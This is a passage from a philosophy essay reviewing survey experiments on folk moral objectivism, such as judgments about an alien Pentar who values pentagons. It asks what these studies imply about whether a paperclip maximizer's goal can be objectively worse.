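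A percentage of responses can't be compared directly with an average rating, but the two sets of findings may be compatible. The people Goodwin and Darley's students called mistaken were supposedly other participants in the research, so they were more like Sam than like a Pentar.

### Whether the Pentar understands what a stabbing is

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suggested a simpler explanation. A participant may assume the Pentar doesn't realize that the passerby minds being stabbed. The classmate and the Pentar would then be judging different acts, and each could be right about the act they had in mind.

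They first repeated the experiment with 610 American adults and found a similar decline.

| Participants | Sam | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 students in New York, one case each | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 61 students in Charleston, all three cases | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 610 American adults, one case each | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

They also asked the 610 adults whether they had assumed the person defending the act understood that the victim would not want to be harmed. Agreement fell in the same way, from 5.7 for the fellow American to 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. People who assumed more understanding were more likely to say that one party must be wrong. But these assumptions only partly explained the results. After Sousa and colleagues took account of them, making the defender a Pentar still lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 before.

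The researchers then rewrote the story so that the victim was innocent and unwilling, and asked participants whether only the American who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. Even then, only 53% chose the first answer when the other judge was a Pentar, compared with 82% when he was also American. Some participants explained that a being without feelings could not tell right from wrong.

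In the next experiment, 238 adults each read one of three descriptions of a Pentar who approved of the stabbing. The table shows their answers.

| The Pentar | Only the American is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels pain and understands that people hate being stabbed | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Feels no pain but understands this | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Neither feels pain nor understands this | 48% | 34% | 18% |

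The middle row is the closest to the paperclip maximizer, which may feel nothing but can work out exactly what its victims feel. Its results suggest that most people would not excuse such an agent just because its psychology is strange. But Sousa and colleagues left the pentagons out of their version of the story, so these participants judged an extraterrestrial without feelings, not one with an unusual goal. If they had known about the goal, some might have thought the Pentar was right by its own standard, and others might have thought it even more obviously wrong.

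Sousa and colleagues think people are objectivists about harm they see as unjust, not about everything. In their last study, 92% of participants agreed it was inherently wrong for a Mamilon to suffocate a healthy child he found ugly, but only 37% agreed when the child was dying of a contagious disease. A goal can seem worthless without being unjust. If a machine made paperclips on a planet that nobody else would ever use, it would wrong no one, so we could learn little from these results about how people would judge its goal.

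### What "both could be correct" might mean

Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, argues that most of these experiments don't measure objectivism. They show only whether people think two conflicting judgments can both be true. A relativist can also say that one of two classmates must be wrong, because their shared culture settles the matter. Beebe uses a case like that of two people in Britain who disagree about which side of the road to drive on. One of them is wrong, but only because of a convention.

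Beebe describes a better questionnaire, by Jennifer Cole Wright, which asks whether an act is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about it. Wright found that 78% of participants answered yes for some moral issues but not others.

Beebe's own explanation is that "wrong" works rather like "I". If I say "I am a dentist" and you say "I am not a dentist", we may both be telling the truth, because "I" refers to a different person each time. Likewise, Beebe thinks, the meaning of "wrong" depends on the moral standards in force where someone uses it. Two students at the same college usually share those standards, so they contradict each other when one calls an act wrong and the other denies it, but a student and a Pentar who disagree in this way may not be contradicting each other.

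He argues for this by elimination. People sometimes say that one party to a moral disagreement must be mistaken. They should always say so if "wrong" means the same thing whoever uses it, and never if it only reports the speaker's attitude. On a third theory, the word keeps its meaning but the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. The students in New York would then have judged both the Pentar and Sam by their own standards and found both wrong about Horace.

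The argument against this third theory depends on the difference between Sam and the Pentar. If Sousa and colleagues are right, much of that difference comes from doubts about what the Pentar understands. The argument also assumes that people recognize what their own words imply. Many people make mistakes in logic puzzles containing the word "if", but we don't conclude that "if" means something unusual to them. Still, the 23% who said that both were correct about the stabbing, even though the Pentar understood it, may be using "wrong" in the way Beebe suggests.

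Beebe also cites an experiment by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018). When two people came from different cultures rather than the same one, participants were just as ready to say that the two disagreed, but less ready to say that one of them had to be wrong. Philosophers who argue from Moral Twin Earth tend to assume that if two people disagree, one of them must be wrong.

People may also have social reasons for choosing an answer. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), propose that someone who says "you could both be right" is showing that they tolerate disagreement. In their first study, 210 Americans read about John, who was described as thinking either that both parties to a moral dispute can be correct by their own standards or that at most one can be. They rated John as more tolerant and empathic, and as a better friend or neighbour, when he held the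 first, relativist view. In another study, participants rated objectivists as more serious about morality.

Perhaps, then, the students were being polite about the Mamilon. Politeness is a less likely explanation for the Pentar, since most people feel no social pressure to respect the customs of extraterrestrials. Moss and colleagues also have mixed evidence that a wish to be liked affects people's answers. Participants changed their answers when asked to give answers that would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But simply telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. Moss and colleagues accept Sousa and colleagues' criticism and don't base their theory on the Pentar.

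### Asking about the goal itself

The participants in these experiments judged opinions about killing a child and stabbing a passerby. They were not asked whether making pentagons is a worse goal than anything else. Someone might be sure that the Pentar is wrong about the stabbing and have no objection to pentagons, or might think that each party is right by its own standards and still regard a universe of pentagons as a terrible waste.

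The story also assumes that the Pentar has an opinion about what is morally permissible. On Yudkowsky's account, a being that cared only about pentagons would have no such opinion. Participants who felt that the classmate and the Pentar weren't discussing the same thing had no way to say so, and could only disagree that one of them must be wrong.

A more direct test could describe two machines on two lifeless planets that nobody else will ever visit. One machine turns its planet into paperclips, and the other covers its planet with forests. Both are highly intelligent and know everything about the two planets. Participants would first say whether one machine's goal is more worth pursuing for its own sake. They could choose the forests, choose the paperclips, or say that the goals are equally worthwhile, that they can't be compared, or that the answer depends on whose values we use.

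Further questions could help distinguish between the theories. The table gives the answers I would expect from a relativist, Yudkowsky, and a moral realist who ranks forests above paperclips.

| Question | Relativist | Yudkowsky | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is growing forests the better goal? | By human values, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it still be better if everyone came to love paperclips? | Not by the values people would then have | Yes | Yes |
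| If the paperclip machine calls its own goal "better", is it mistaken? | Not by its own values | No, it means something else by the word | Yes |

Only the third question separates Yudkowsky from the realist. The researchers could add a fourth, asking whether the paperclip machine has any reason to change its goal even if it will never care about forests. That would test whether people think the standard has authority, not just that it ranks paperclips lower. The researchers could also replace the forests with staples. Participants who insisted that staples were the better goal would probably be reacting to something other than the goal's worth, such as which product they find more useful.

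### What counting answers can settle

Surveys are good evidence about meaning, because what a word means depends largely on how people use it. If most people said that forests would still be better after everyone came to love paperclips, this would count against the theory that "better" refers to whatever people value at the time. If most also said that the machine was mistaken, Yudkowsky would have to explain why people talk as if it were discussing the same subject. But people can use a word for something that doesn't exist. A survey in a seventeenth-century village might have shown that "witch" meant someone with magical powers, but it would not have shown that witches existed. So Pigden's error theory could still be true even if everyone used "better" in an objective sense.

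Philosophers have thought about the question for longer than most students. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of about 1,800 philosophers. On the question about moral realism, 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% anti-realism. Most of the rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

These figures are a reason not to dismiss realism as a beginner's mistake, but they don't measure how many philosophers think the maximizer ought to change its goal. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "moral realism" meant, and some may have had in mind a weaker kind that doesn't require objectivity. Even realists of the stronger kind can disagree about whether moral facts give the maximizer any reason to act, and Eklund's rival words for "ought" are a problem for them too.

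A majority also can't give a standard authority. If it could, the maximizer could win authority for the paperclip count by copying itself.
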